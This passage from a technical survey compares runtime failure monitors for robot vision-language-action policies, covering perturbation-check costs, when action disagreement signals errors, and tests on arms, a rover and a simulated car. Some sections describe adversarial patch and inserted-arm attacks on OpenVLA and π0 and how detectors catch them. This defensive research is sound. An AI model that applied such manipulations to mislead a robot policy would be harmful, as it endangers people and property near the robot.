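| SmolVLA | 208 ms | 1,200 ms | 1,042 ms | 4 |

Running four perturbed copies would slow OpenVLA from 9.6 to 1.9 Hz on this hardware. SmolVLA is the slowest of the five policies but has the most time to run the copies, because each of its chunks contains 50 actions. However, the robot acts on older images as it executes a long chunk.

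These speeds are without most of the available optimizations. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got a policy of π0's size to run at 30 Hz on one consumer graphics card. Four extra passes would reduce that to 6 Hz, the speed of OpenVLA in 2024 without the check. Their robot caught a falling pen with a reaction time under 200 ms, and a check that delayed the motion by another 133 ms might well make it miss. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a small policy that takes 7.4 ms per inference on an RTX 4090 after optimization. Five passes would take 37 ms, which allows 27 decisions per second.

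These checks are harder to run on a computer small enough for the robot to carry. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 open models in 19 configurations on one such computer, a Jetson AGX Thor. Each inference took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds, and only 10 configurations could produce the 20 actions per second that LIBERO's simulator executes. The other nine left no time for a check. The fastest model, X-VLA, takes 77 ms to produce 30 actions that last 1.5 seconds, which leaves time for 18 altered copies. The slowest, VLA-0, takes 6.3 seconds to produce eight actions that last 0.4 seconds.

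Optimization can also offset the time the check adds. Compilation, specialized software and lower numerical precision together made π0.5 run 7.2 times faster on the Jetson, so five passes would take less time than one did before. But lower precision slightly changes the policy's actions, so the monitor should run the original and the copies at the same precision, or it will count rounding differences as disagreement.

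### Measured costs of perturbation checks

BYOVLA, Hancock and colleagues' system for editing distracting regions, took about 2 seconds to segment the image, probe the regions and edit them. Octo, the policy it was used with, runs at 13 Hz and could have completed about 26 ordinary inferences in that time. BYOVLA also queried GPT-4o once per episode, which took up to 3 more seconds. Probing alone took less than the full 2 seconds, and a monitor that alters the whole image needs neither segmentation nor editing.

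Hancock and colleagues usually avoided most of this computation by probing once, at the start of an episode, and reusing the result. Probing at every step didn't help further in their static scenes. A runtime monitor can't save time this way, because it has to detect decisions that become fragile later in the episode.

Kalita and Singh ran image classifiers seven times per input, once on the original image and six times on altered versions. This took 7.9 times as long as a single pass for VGG-16 and 15.2 times as long for MobileNetV2. The time beyond sevenfold probably comes mostly from altering the images. MobileNetV2 is a small network with a short forward pass, so the same image processing adds proportionally more to its running time. For a VLA model that takes 100 ms per pass, a few milliseconds of blurring would add only a few percent.

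MarMot, the driving monitor, adds one pass through the network for each relation it checks. Ayerdi and colleagues timed it on the rover's own computer, which ran the network without a graphics processor. At ten images per second, each check had to finish within 0.1 seconds. Four of the five relations met this limit, but the noise relation took 0.169 seconds. Ayerdi and colleagues suspect this was because their code built a separate noise array as large as the image before combining the two. Processor use averaged 52 to 55 percent, and memory use was slightly under 40 percent. They measured one relation at a time, so running all five in sequence would take the sum of their times, which might exceed the limit.

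### Running the copies together

A graphics processor can run several copies at once as a batch. *SAFE* reports that generating ten actions instead of one made π0 only 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower on an RTX 3090. But all ten actions came from the same unaltered image, so the software may have processed that image only once. Ten altered images would each need processing, so the saving would be smaller.

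How much smaller depends on whether arithmetic or reading memory limits the processor. A network layer with *n* weights, stored in two bytes each, performs about 2 · *M* · *n* arithmetic operations to process *M* tokens and reads 2 · *n* bytes of weights, which is *M* operations per byte. By its specifications, the Jetson can perform 258 trillion operations and read 273 billion bytes per second, or about 945 operations per byte. With fewer than 945 tokens, the layer spends most of its time reading weights, so extra copies add little time because they all use the same weights. Above 945 tokens, the time grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

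π0.5 reads 712 tokens of images and text per inference. Five copies make 3,560 tokens, so this stage would take at least 3,560/945 ≈ 3.8 times as long as it does for one copy. The later steps that turn noise into actions handle far fewer tokens, and there five copies should cost little more than one. Real software often falls well short of these limits, so an engineer has to time the batch on the actual robot.

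Batching also needs more memory, because the copies share the weights but each stores its own intermediate results. OpenVLA's language model stores about half a megabyte per token, so each 291-token copy adds roughly 150 MB. That is small next to the 15 GB of weights, but it can matter on a GPU that the weights almost fill.

If the original image is batched with its perturbed copies, its action isn't ready until the whole batch finishes. Running the original first and the copies as a second batch produces the action sooner but requires reading the weights twice.

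### Reusing intermediate results

When the monitor alters one camera image, the instruction, the joint readings and the other cameras' images stay the same. Most VLA models first pass each image through a vision encoder. If the encoder processes the images separately, the monitor can reuse the encodings of the unaltered images.

The monitor can reuse less of the language model's computation, because the language model processes images and text together. In OpenVLA, the image tokens come before the instruction, so changing them changes the intermediate results for every word that follows. In π0.5, image and text tokens all influence one another, so changing any of them affects the rest. For both policies, the monitor has to repeat nearly all of the language model's computation.

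The perturbation check also has to repeat action generation, which Xu and colleagues found to be the largest stage in 14 of their 19 Jetson configurations, where it took 42 to 99 percent of inference time. Repeated sampling from an unaltered image takes less compute because only action generation has to run again.

For policies that output actions as tokens, a monitor could in principle check for disagreement in a single pass. With OpenVLA, it would feed in the original seven tokens with the altered image and compute which token the network would now output at each position, rather than generate seven tokens again one by one. The first mismatch shows where the action would start to change. This doesn't produce the complete alternative action, so the monitor can't compute the usual variance, and the threshold would need to be recalibrated.

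Image resizing and other preprocessing on the CPU can become a bottleneck once the network is fast. For GR00T N1.7 on the Jetson, preprocessing grew from 12 to 39 percent of inference time as optimization shortened everything else. Perturbing the image after resizing avoids repeating this work for every copy, but the perturbation scale then applies to the resized image.

### Using fewer copies

The best evidence on how many copies are enough comes from Lee and Har, who perturbed the policy's weights rather than its inputs. They tested different numbers of model variants and averaged the AUROC over 12 suites with altered scenes. Their count includes the unperturbed policy, so two variants require one extra pass.

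| Variants | Extra passes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.860 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.863 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.866 |

One extra pass gave about 96 percent of the improvement over chance that four gave. Each perturbation was drawn once and kept for the whole episode, so a single random change to the weights was nearly as informative as four.

One altered image may not represent the others well. Shifting an image left can leave the action unchanged when shifting it right would have changed it. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, using only one of the six alterations often changed which networks appeared more stable. The rank correlation with the six-alteration ordering was 0.44, so about 72 percent of pairs of networks came out in the same order. With three alterations, the figure was 84 percent, and with five, it was 94 percent. These rankings compare the average stability of whole networks,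 not single predictions, but they suggest that a monitor that uses one altered copy per check should at least vary the alteration between checks.

Averaging over successive checks can replace some of the perturbed copies, though it makes the monitor respond more slowly. For small Gaussian pixel noise and one action dimension, the squared change in action from a single copy has a standard deviation equal to 141 percent of its mean. Averaging over four copies reduces this to 71 percent. Using one copy per check, with fresh noise each time, and averaging over five checks reduces it to 63 percent if the policy's sensitivity stays about the same. A monitor with one copy must compare the action for that copy with the action for the original input, because the variance of a single prediction is always zero.

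### Checking less often

With action chunks, the check runs at most once per inference instead of once per action. *VLALagBench* (2026) describes a robot that executes the first five actions of a ten-action chunk and then switches to a new one. At 20 actions per second, the checks are 250 ms apart. If the robot executes all ten actions, the gap is 500 ms and the check uses half as much compute per second, but a cup that slips just after a check goes unnoticed for twice as long. Checking only every second chunk also halves the compute and doubles the gap.

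Another option is to run the copies only when a signal that takes little compute suggests a problem. If the signal triggers a check with four copies in 20 percent of inferences, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 passes per inference, but the worst case is still five. Triggers are also likely to cluster when a delay would do the most harm, so the computer has to be fast enough for several full checks in a row.

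*Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a graded version of this idea to decide how many altered images take part in its vote. The number is

*N* = *N*max · *U*,

where *U* is the normalized entropy of the action tokens and *N*max is 3. At an entropy of one third the method adds one image, and at two thirds it adds two. The paper chose the limit of 3 for voting, where more copies lowered success, so it isn't evidence that three copies are enough for an alarm.

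A monitor that uses token entropy to decide how many perturbed copies to run would run few or none when the policy is confident but wrong. In *SAFE*'s tests, OpenVLA's token entropy separated failures from successes no better than chance or only slightly better, so it is a poor trigger for that model. Regression and flow-based policies can't use this trigger. Even for token policies, the entropy is known only after the original pass, so the copies can't share a batch with it.

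Kalita and Singh's work on image classifiers suggests a stricter rule for skipping the check. They measure how far the six alterations move the network's class scores on calibration images, then use conformal calibration to set a threshold for the margin, the gap between the scores of the first and second choices. If a new image's margin exceeds the threshold, the network will almost certainly make the same choice under all six alterations, so they need not be run. At a 5 percent error level, an average of 23 percent of images exceeded the threshold, and skipping the check on those would reduce the average from seven passes per image to about 5.6. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, less than 1 percent exceeded it, so the rule would save almost no computation.

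### Running the check beside the controller

The robot can start executing the original action while the same processor, or a second one, runs the check on the copies. Suppose π0.5 has just produced ten actions, which last 500 ms. Running four copies in sequence on a second H100 takes another 446 ms, so a warning arrives when the robot has almost finished its ninth action. On the same processor, the copies would also compete with the next inference for processor time.

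Ayerdi and colleagues tested how much a late warning matters by requiring alarms to come a given time before the rover left the track. For failures caused by a sudden change in the camera image or the surroundings, requiring one to two seconds of warning made detection much worse. The rover often left the track soon after such a change. When they had damaged the driving network itself, requiring even four seconds of warning barely reduced MarMot's detection, because the abnormal scores began well in advance. A robot arm that slowly drifts off course may resemble the second case, but one about to knock over a glass needs the warning before it moves.

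### Monitors that need only one pass

Some monitors add almost nothing to inference time because they use features, the numbers the policy already computes internally. SAFE feeds these features to a small network that outputs a failure score in less than 1 ms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports about 1 ms per step for a similar monitor, compared with 2.3 seconds for a separate vision-language model that processes the video. Monitors that sample many actions have more overhead, so both papers omitted them from some or all of their real-robot tests.

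In return, these monitors need access to the inside of the network. A company that rents a policy through an online service may receive only the actions, so it can alter the input but can't read the features. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek also learn from rollouts labelled as successes or failures, though the labels don't have to mark when a failure happened. The data for SAFE's real-robot experiments included 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, which meant running 780 rollouts and letting the robot fail in 390 of them.

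Some monitors don't need failed rollouts. Lee and Har used only 50 successful rollouts per suite to fit two monitors that detect unfamiliar features. SAFE also evaluates a version of Agia's chunk comparison that needs less compute. It uses one prediction from each inference, and its score requires neither features nor failed rollouts. This version doesn't work for OpenVLA, which doesn't predict chunks.

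Lee and Har suggest distillation to reduce the compute their method needs. An engineer would compute disagreement scores offline, with as many passes as necessary, and train a small network to predict them from a single pass. The training would need no labelled failures, because the scores are the targets. The small network would still have to predict high disagreement in situations it had never encountered, where its own output is least reliable.

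## When disagreement reveals an error and when it does not

A monitor based on disagreement works only if wrong actions are unstable more often than right ones. An action is stable if the policy predicts nearly the same action from every altered copy of the observation. Stability and correctness can combine in four ways:

| | The action is right | The action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | No alarm, and none needed | Missed error |
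| Unstable | False alarm | Error caught |

Suppose a policy makes 100 decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and eight in each group are unstable. The monitor catches 40 percent of the errors and interrupts 10 percent of the right decisions, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. If 32 of the right decisions were unstable instead of eight, the monitor would still catch 40 percent of the errors, but it would also interrupt 40 percent of the right decisions, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

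### The four cases on a robot

When an arm crosses an empty table toward a cup, the policy's action is usually both stable and correct. Slightly more noise in the image changes neither the cup's position nor the motion the policy predicts. *RobustVLA* reports that VLA models tolerate mild disturbances to their inputs and lose robustness to observation errors only when the errors are large, so many ordinary decisions are probably also stable and correct.

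In one failure that Lee and Har recorded on LIBERO-PRO, the policy was probably stable and wrong. It grasped a bowl correctly, then put it down where the plate had been in training, although the plate had been moved. If the policy had memorized the destination, a small change to the image should have little effect on where it puts the bowl. Zhou and colleagues found the same behavior when they moved the object to be grasped. The hand went to the old location, and the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object had moved by more than 0.2 units in the simulator.

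However, no published test appears to have measured how stable the bowl failure is when the image changes. Lee and Har's score, which comes from perturbing the weights, crossed its alarm threshold before the robot failed. Unlike perturbing the image, perturbing the weights may disturb the memorized motion itself. Not all policies memorize positions this rigidly, either. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a newer policy that succeeded in 96.5 percent of episodes on LIBERO's object suite, both in the original layouts and with positions swapped.

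An action can be both unstable and wrong. For example, a policy might reach for a cup's reflection in a glossy table, but reach for the real cup on half of the altered copies. The disagreement is then large, and the alarm is justified. Lee and Har show a related failure in which the policy opened a drawer but couldn't grasp a bowl whose appearance had changed. Their score again crossed the threshold in time, though here too it measured disagreement between actions produced with perturbed weights.

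In the earlier bottle example, the policy passes the bottle on the right for some copies and on the left for others. This instability is harmless because both routes work, and the disagreement should be brief. Once the hand has started round the right side, the left route is no longer a good option and the copies should agree again, so requiring several high scores in a row would filter out some of these false alarms. But the instability is harmless only if the policy keeps to one route. If it switches sides at every inference, the hand moves back and forth in front of the bottle and the alarm is correct.

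*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) handles harmless disagreement by measuring how much is normal. The system defends VLA policies against attacks that corrupt one region of the camera image. It covers parts of the image with masks and compares the resulting action chunks. Because chunks with the same effect needn't match exactly, it divides each difference by the typical difference for the same pair of masks in unattacked episodes. Suppose the actions normally differ by 0.01 for one pair and by 0.10 for another. A difference of 0.08 is then eight times the normal amount for the first pair and less than normal for the second. These typical values depend on the masks and not on the moment, so they wouldn't increase when the robot reaches the bottle.

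### When a classifier's label can flip

Image classifiers are simple enough for an exact analysis of when instability is informative. Kalita and Singh start from the scores a network gives to the possible classes. Let γ be the margin on the unaltered image, and let Δ(*i*) be the amount by which an alteration changes the score of class *i*. The size of the whole change is

‖Δ‖ = √(Σᵢ Δ(*i*)²).

They prove that the alteration can flip the label only if

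γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

The proof takes three steps. Let *z* be the original scores, A the original first choice, and B a class that overtakes it.

1. Before the alteration, A leads every other class by at least the margin, so γ ≤ *z*(A) − *z*(B).
2. After the alteration, B has caught up, so *z*(A) + Δ(A) ≤ *z*(B) + Δ(B). Rearranging gives *z*(A) − *z*(B) ≤ Δ(B) − Δ(A), and therefore γ ≤ Δ(B) − Δ(A).
3. For any two numbers, (*b* − *a*)² ≤ 2(*a*² + *b*²), because the right side is larger by (*a* + *b*)². So Δ(B) − Δ(A) is at most √2 · √(Δ(A)² + Δ(B)²), which is at most √2 · ‖Δ‖ because the other classes can only add to the sum.

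Suppose a network gives an image scores of 5 for cup, 3 for bowl and 1 for plate, so the margin is 2. A slight blur changes the scores by −0.6, +0.8 and 0. This change has size 1, and √2 · 1 ≈ 1.41 is less than the margin, so the label can't flip. Cup still leads bowl by 4.4 to 3.8. If a stronger blur doubles each change, the size is 2, and √2 · 2 ≈ 2.83 exceeds the margin. Bowl now leads cup by 4.6 to 3.8. A change of +1.2, +1.6 and 0 also has size 2 but leaves cup ahead by 6.2 to 4.6, so a change this large can flip the label but doesn't always do so.

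### Why disagreement can be redundant

Whether altering the image flips the chosen action depends on the margin between the top two action scores and on how the alteration moves the scores. The original forward pass already gives the margin, so running the policy on altered copies adds information only about the movement. That information helps find errors only if the scores move differently when the original prediction is wrong than when it is right.

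Suppose 100 images all receive the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the network is right about 80 of them. An alteration flips 30 percent of the right predictions and 30 percent of the wrong ones, so 24 right predictions and six wrong ones flip. Six of the 30 flipped predictions and 14 of the 70 others are wrong, which is 20 percent in both groups, so a flip adds no information about errors beyond the scores. If the alteration flipped 60 percent of the wrong predictions and still 30 percent of the right ones, a third of the flipped predictions would be wrong, compared with an eighth of the rest, and the check would be worth running.

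Kalita and Singh prove the general version. If right and wrong predictions with the same original scores move in the same way under perturbation, no combination of those scores and the disagreement can have a higher AUROC than the best use of the scores alone. In that case disagreement adds nothing to what the scores already contain, although the best use of the scores may still be better than plain confidence.

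### Tests on clean images

Whether right and wrong predictions really move alike is an empirical question. Kalita and Singh first compared plain confidence with their combined score from the six alterations (the consistency score) and with one of its two parts, the share of labels preserved. The AUROCs for separating correct predictions from errors were:

| Networks | Confidence | Consistency score | Share of labels preserved |
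|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, frozen | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, frozen | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Convolutional, fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

The frozen convolutional networks kept the weights they had learned from another photo collection, and only a final layer learned the new task. For these networks, consistency trailed confidence by 0.057 (95 percent interval 0.043 to 0.073). It trailed in all 16 combinations of network and image collection, even though it used extra forward passes.

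In a second test, the researchers sorted the images into ten groups by margin and checked whether, within each group, the size of the change in scores separated errors from correct predictions. The average AUROC was 0.515, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of 84 runs. So at a given margin, the scores changed by almost the same amount for correct and incorrect predictions. The consistency score beats chance mainly because predictions with small margins flip more often, and computing the margin requires no altered copies.

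The check was weakest on high-confidence predictions, where a second opinion would be most valuable. Each run had about 600 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, of which about 15 were wrong. For detecting these errors, the share of preserved labels had an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance, while the margin still reached 0.773. The network usually repeats its confident errors on the altered copies.

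Averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies did beat plain confidence, raising the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 for the fully trained networks. Averaging can improve the network's estimate of how likely each class is, whereas counting disagreements discards much of that information. This method doesn't carry over directly to robot monitors, because the average of two good actions may be a bad one, as in the bottle example.

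Kalita and Singh also traced one source of stable errors. Scans showing drusen (small deposits under the retina) made up 8 percent of the retinal training images but a quarter of the test images. One frozen network recognized only 12 percent of the drusen images, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other answers.

They tested whether the imbalance was responsible by removing 98 percent of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training set. The network then labeled birds and cats correctly only 9 percent of the time, down from 77 percent. Yet its labels for these images were almost as consistent as before, with 82 percent staying the same when the images were altered, down from 87 percent. Robot policies may make stable errors for the same reason, since demonstrations in which a plate always stands in the same place are an extreme form of unbalanced data.

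### Noisy images

The redundancy argument does not hold when the original scores are corrupted. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 fully trained networks on a public set of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. On the four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. On blurred images it was about 0.04 worse, and over all 19 corruptions it scored slightly below plain confidence (0.828 against 0.835).

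Noise made the networks badly overconfident, with average confidence 0.38 above accuracy. Blur was the most useful alteration. On noisy images, it alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterward probably depended on the noise. Two images with the same scores can therefore react differently to blurring, because the network may have recognized the object in one while noise produced the answer in the other.

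It is hard to know when to trust the check. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to combine consistency with confidence. When they trained it on labelled examples of noise, adding consistency raised the AUROC under noise by 0.13. The gain was only 0.009 when they trained it on clean images alone, and 0.002 when they trained it on every kind of corruption except noise. For blur, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046 when the model was trained on other kinds of corruption. An engineer who expects camera noise in dim light could reasonably include blurred copies, but these results give little reason to expect the copies to help with unanticipated problems.

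### Feature squeezing and manipulated images

An attacker can also corrupt the scores by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network choose the wrong class. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed detecting such images by comparing predictions, several years before anyone applied the idea to VLA models. A "squeezer" simplifies the image, for example by storing fewer levels of each color or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. The detector runs the network on the original and the squeezed image and adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities.

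If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to cup and 0.1 to bowl on the original image, but 0.2 and 0.8 on the squeezed image, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. With several squeezers, the detector keeps the highest score, since different squeezers undo different manipulations. The threshold is a score that no more than 5 percent of normal images exceed.

Against eleven attacks that didn't take the detector into account, the best combinations caught 98 percent of successful manipulations on handwritten digits and about 85 percent on two photo collections. On CIFAR-10, one of the photo collections, the same detector caught every image from some attacks but only 21 percent from another.

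The choice of squeezer mattered just as much. Reducing each color to a single bit worked well on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it changed the predictions for so many unmanipulated images that the threshold had to rise to 1.9997, at which the detector caught 1.3 percent of the manipulations. Median smoothing over two-by-two pixel blocks caught 84 percent.

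Kalita and Singh's six mild alterations work in a similar way. They attacked the 14 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks with a standard method that ignored the check, and measured how well each score separated clean images from attacked ones:

| Largest change to any pixel value (0 to 255) | Consistency score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

The AUROC for confidence falls below 0.5 because the attacks make the networks more confident in the wrong class than they normally are in the right one. For the two stronger attacks, flagging high confidence would have done better than consistency, since reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.02 into 0.98. But this would also flag the network's best ordinary predictions, and it couldn't find ordinary errors. Consistency doesn't need to be reversed, though measuring how far the alterations moved the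 network's internal features worked better than consistency, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.94.

An attacker who knows about the check can defeat it, but in Kalita and Singh's tests this cost the attack most of its success.

### Attacked robot policies

Wang, Xu and Li (2026) compared attack detectors for OpenVLA and π0, including feature squeezing, in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. The comparison provides direct evidence about altering a robot policy's input, although they don't specify the squeezers. For each attack, they used 280 clean and 280 attacked camera images from each of four LIBERO suites.

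Seven of the attacks on OpenVLA place a small printed patch in the scene. The patches cut the success rate from 53–78 percent to at most 10 percent, and feature squeezing separated attacked from clean images with average AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93. The actions under these attacks are both wrong and unstable, and the check detects most of them.

Another manipulation, which adds a picture of a second robot arm to the image, was about as destructive, leaving OpenVLA with success rates of 1 to 7 percent, but feature squeezing reached only 0.53. The extra arm is large and looks natural, so smoothing the image or reducing its colors probably doesn't remove it. The policy's predictions were about as consistent as on clean images while it failed almost every task, making this the clearest measured example of a robot policy that is stable under changes to its input but wrong.

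On π0, feature squeezing detected the most harmful patch almost perfectly (0.995) but the second arm poorly (0.62), even though the arm reduced success from 85–95% to 25–61%. Two other patches scored 0.57 and 0.71. They did less damage, and none on one suite, so their low scores may partly reflect manipulated images that hadn't changed the policy's actions much.

An independent measurement can expose an error that the policy repeats on every altered copy. To detect the second arm, Wang and colleagues use the robot's joint sensors to work out where its own arm must appear in the image, then check whether the policy's visual features place the arm there. This raised the AUROC for detecting the second arm to 0.97 on OpenVLA and 0.95 on π0.

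*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to decide whether a corrupted image matters. When a pattern covers part of π0's camera image, the system reconstructs the hidden area and runs the policy on both the original and repaired images. If the first three motions agree, the robot executes the action from the unrepaired image, since the pattern evidently made no difference to that decision. Success with such patterns rose from 49.3 to 90.3 percent. That result is for the complete system, so most of the gain may come from the reconstruction.

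### How far the argument carries to robots

Kalita and Singh tested only image classifiers, so applying their argument to robot policies is an inference. Their argument best fits policies that output action tokens, because each token is a choice between scored candidates and the flip inequality holds for any such choice.

The meaning of a flip is less clear, because a change to a neighboring bin barely changes the hand's motion, while a change to a distant bin changes it a lot, and the margin could be the same in both cases. A fair test would therefore compare the disagreement with the spread of motions implied by the original token probabilities, not just with the probability of the first choice.

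Token entropy predicted OpenVLA's failures poorly in *SAFE*, which suggests that the model's original probabilities contain little information about failure. If changing the image also shifts right and wrong actions by similar amounts, disagreement should predict failure no better, and in Mahato and Ren's test it was close to chance. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two studies used different tasks and definitions of failure.

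The argument applies less well to regression policies, which have no comparable confidence value for disagreement to duplicate. The check could therefore be more useful for them, but it also loses the main reason it worked on classifiers, where disagreement mostly reflected the margin. A regression policy may still have something like a hidden margin. Near the point where it switches from the right side of the bottle to the left, a tiny change in the image can change its output a lot. Testing altered copies of the image would reveal this sensitivity, which isn't visible in the single action the policy normally outputs. Whether the robot also tends to fail near these switching points depends on the policy and the task.

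Flow-based policies also lack a practical confidence value, but they can sample several actions from the same image. If those actions already split between left and right, finding the same split across altered images adds little information. The useful check for these policies compares disagreement across altered images with the spread of actions from the unaltered image, using the same number of forward passes for each.

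## Measured performance on robots and against other monitors

In the most direct test on a robot policy, action disagreement predicted failure no better than chance. Mahato and Ren had OpenVLA attempt five of the LIBERO-10 tasks in simulation, 20 times each, first with normal camera images and then with a black rectangle covering part of each image. The rectangle cut the success rate from 57 to 17 percent.

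Mahato and Ren computed the score by jittering copies of each image and averaging the variance of OpenVLA's actions. They then tested whether the score was higher in the last 15 steps before a failure than at other steps of the same episodes. The AUROC was 0.496. They don't report the jitter size or the number of copies.

On the same question, a linear probe of layer 16 reached 0.972. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside that layer, with weights chosen to make the sum high for steps shortly before a failure and low for all other steps.

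### What limits the OpenVLA result

The probe had a large advantage because Mahato and Ren fitted it to labelled steps from episodes with the same tasks, starting positions, random seed and type of occlusion as the test episodes. It may have learned to recognize particular episodes rather than signs of approaching failure. When they applied it without refitting to images with a different fault, a sideways shift with black borders, its AUROC fell to 0.689. This test still reused the same starting positions and seed.

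The probe's precision, the share of flagged steps that come shortly before a failure, is also less impressive than its AUROC. Averaged over all thresholds, precision was 0.352, so roughly two in three flagged steps were outside the 15-step window before a failure. Steps inside that window are rare, so the probe can give many false warnings and still have an AUROC close to 1.

Mahato and Ren measured an AUROC of 0.496 for action disagreement, but they compared steps only within failed episodes, so the result doesn't rule out that failed attempts have higher disagreement overall. If disagreement were 5 throughout every failed episode and 1 throughout every successful one, a monitor could separate the two perfectly, but this test would give an AUROC of 0.5 because disagreement wouldn't rise before the failure.

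The failure times are also uncertain, because a program set them and nobody checked them against the video. The program marked a failure when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped an object or had hardly moved closer to its target over 25 steps. If none of these happened, it used the end of the episode. When the failure was a lack of progress, the whole 15-step window falls within a period when the arm was already stuck. A stuck policy may predict nearly the same useless action from every copy of the image, which would make disagreement low where it should be high if the check works.

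The experiment also covers only one model and one seed. It is good evidence against using this version of the check to time a warning for OpenVLA, but weak evidence about other policies or perturbations.

### Altered images on a rover and a simulated car

MarMot, the driving monitor, did better. Ayerdi and colleagues recorded a small rover leaving a taped track on two circuits. In some recordings, they used faulty driving networks trained with wrong labels, noisy images or an unsuitable learning rate. In others, a filter added fog, blur or a similar defect to the camera images. In the rest, they changed the surroundings, for example by covering a line or shining a flashlight. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each monitor raised an alarm, with a slash between the results for the two circuits.

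| Monitor | Faulty networks | Image filters | Changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 83 / 83 | 6 / 8 | 22 / 0 |
| Reduced brightness | 83 / 83 | 15 / 33 | 33 / 33 |
| Changed saturation | 77 / 77 | 6 / 4 | 22 / 33 |
| Blur | 83 / 83 | 4 / 12 | 0 / 22 |
| Horizontal flip | 100 / 100 | 35 / 65 | 44 / 56 |
| Ten separately trained networks | 53 / 33 | 31 / 37 | 11 / 11 |
| Random dropout | 50 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
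| Best autoencoder | 12 / 9 | 17 / 27 | 18 / 11 |

There were 30 recordings of faulty networks per circuit and 52 of image filters, but only nine of changed surroundings, so each of those nine accounts for 11 percentage points.

The strongest relation, the horizontal flip, moves almost everything in the image and requires the steering to reverse. It tests whether the network treats left and right alike, rather than whether its output is stable under small perturbations. The relations closest to the check for robot arms are noise, blur and brightness, and these missed most of the failures caused by image filters.

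Part of the gap between the columns comes from how much time there was to raise an alarm. A faulty network typically drove for 20 to 40 seconds before leaving the track, and an alarm at any point counted. After an image filter came on, the rover left the track in five to seven seconds.

With added noise, 25 of the 30 recordings of faulty networks on each circuit raised an alarm, and no normal lap did. Those 25 alone contribute 25/30, or 0.833, to the AUROC. This is exactly the reported value, so the other five recordings must have scored below practically every normal lap. Ayerdi and colleagues made five recordings for each fault setting, so the five misses may all come from one setting that produced networks that hardly responded to the image. Of the five relations, only the flip exposes a network like that. If so, the misses are stable errors that a small perturbation can't reveal.

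The flip also raised many false alarms. The rover completed every lap that Ayerdi and colleagues recorded with milder filters or slightly faulty networks. On the first circuit, the flip still raised an alarm in 50 percent of the filtered laps and 53 percent of the laps with faulty networks. Noise raised an alarm in none of the filtered laps and 7 percent of the others.

A higher threshold would solve the problem for faulty networks, since every network that left the track had a higher flip score than every network that stayed on it. No threshold would work well for image filters on the first circuit, where the AUROC for separating harmful filters from harmless ones was 0.396, so the harmless ones tended to score higher. This may be partly because the rover drove a whole lap with the harmless filters but only a few seconds with the harmful ones.

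The monitors ranked differently on the simulated car, which used Dave-2, a steering network that Nvidia designed. The car left the road 65 times in rain, fog, snow and changing daylight. An autoencoder detected all 65 departures, while the flip, again the best relation, detected 54 percent. Noise and reduced brightness each detected 34 percent, and blur detected none.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error marks an unusual image. This method doesn't use the steering network's output. It is well suited to fog and snow, which make the whole scene look unusual. Its false-alarm rate was 17 percent, compared with 20 percent for the flip, though both figures come from only about ten stretches of normal driving.

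On the simulated car, the saturation change detected the most faulty Dave-2 networks, 88 percent, compared with 79 percent for the autoencoder. The flip detected 43 percent, the fewest of any relation, although it had detected every faulty network on the rover, so the rover results were a poor guide to choosing a relation for the simulated car.

### Other ways to produce disagreement

A monitor can make a policy disagree with itself without touching the camera image. Four methods are common, and each measures something different.

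Repeated sampling gives a policy with random outputs the same observation several times and measures the spread of its actions. A wide spread means that the policy has learned several ways to act in that situation, or hasn't learned any particular one. The method can't detect a policy that makes the same mistake every time. *Perturbation-Based Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) shows such a case, in which π0.5 repeatedly tries and fails to move a plate. Its sampled actions stay close together throughout, while actions from perturbed versions of the network spread apart.

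**Overlapping chunks.** When the robot executes only part of each chunk, a monitor such as Agia's can compare the old and new chunks' actions for the same moments. If the old chunk moves the hand left and the new one moves it right, the policy has changed its plan. The camera image also changes between the two predictions, as in a perturbation check, but here the change is real, so the score rises when someone moves a cup, even if the policy reacts correctly. The method also needs chunks that overlap, and those in Lee and Har's real-arm experiments did not, because the arm completed all 16 actions before each new prediction.

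**Separately trained models.** An engineer trains several policies on the same demonstrations from different random starting weights. The policies should agree where the demonstrations determine the action, but may choose different actions elsewhere. On the rover, ten such networks detected 31 and 37 percent of the failures from image filters, more than any monitor except the flip. Training several copies of a model with billions of parameters is expensive.

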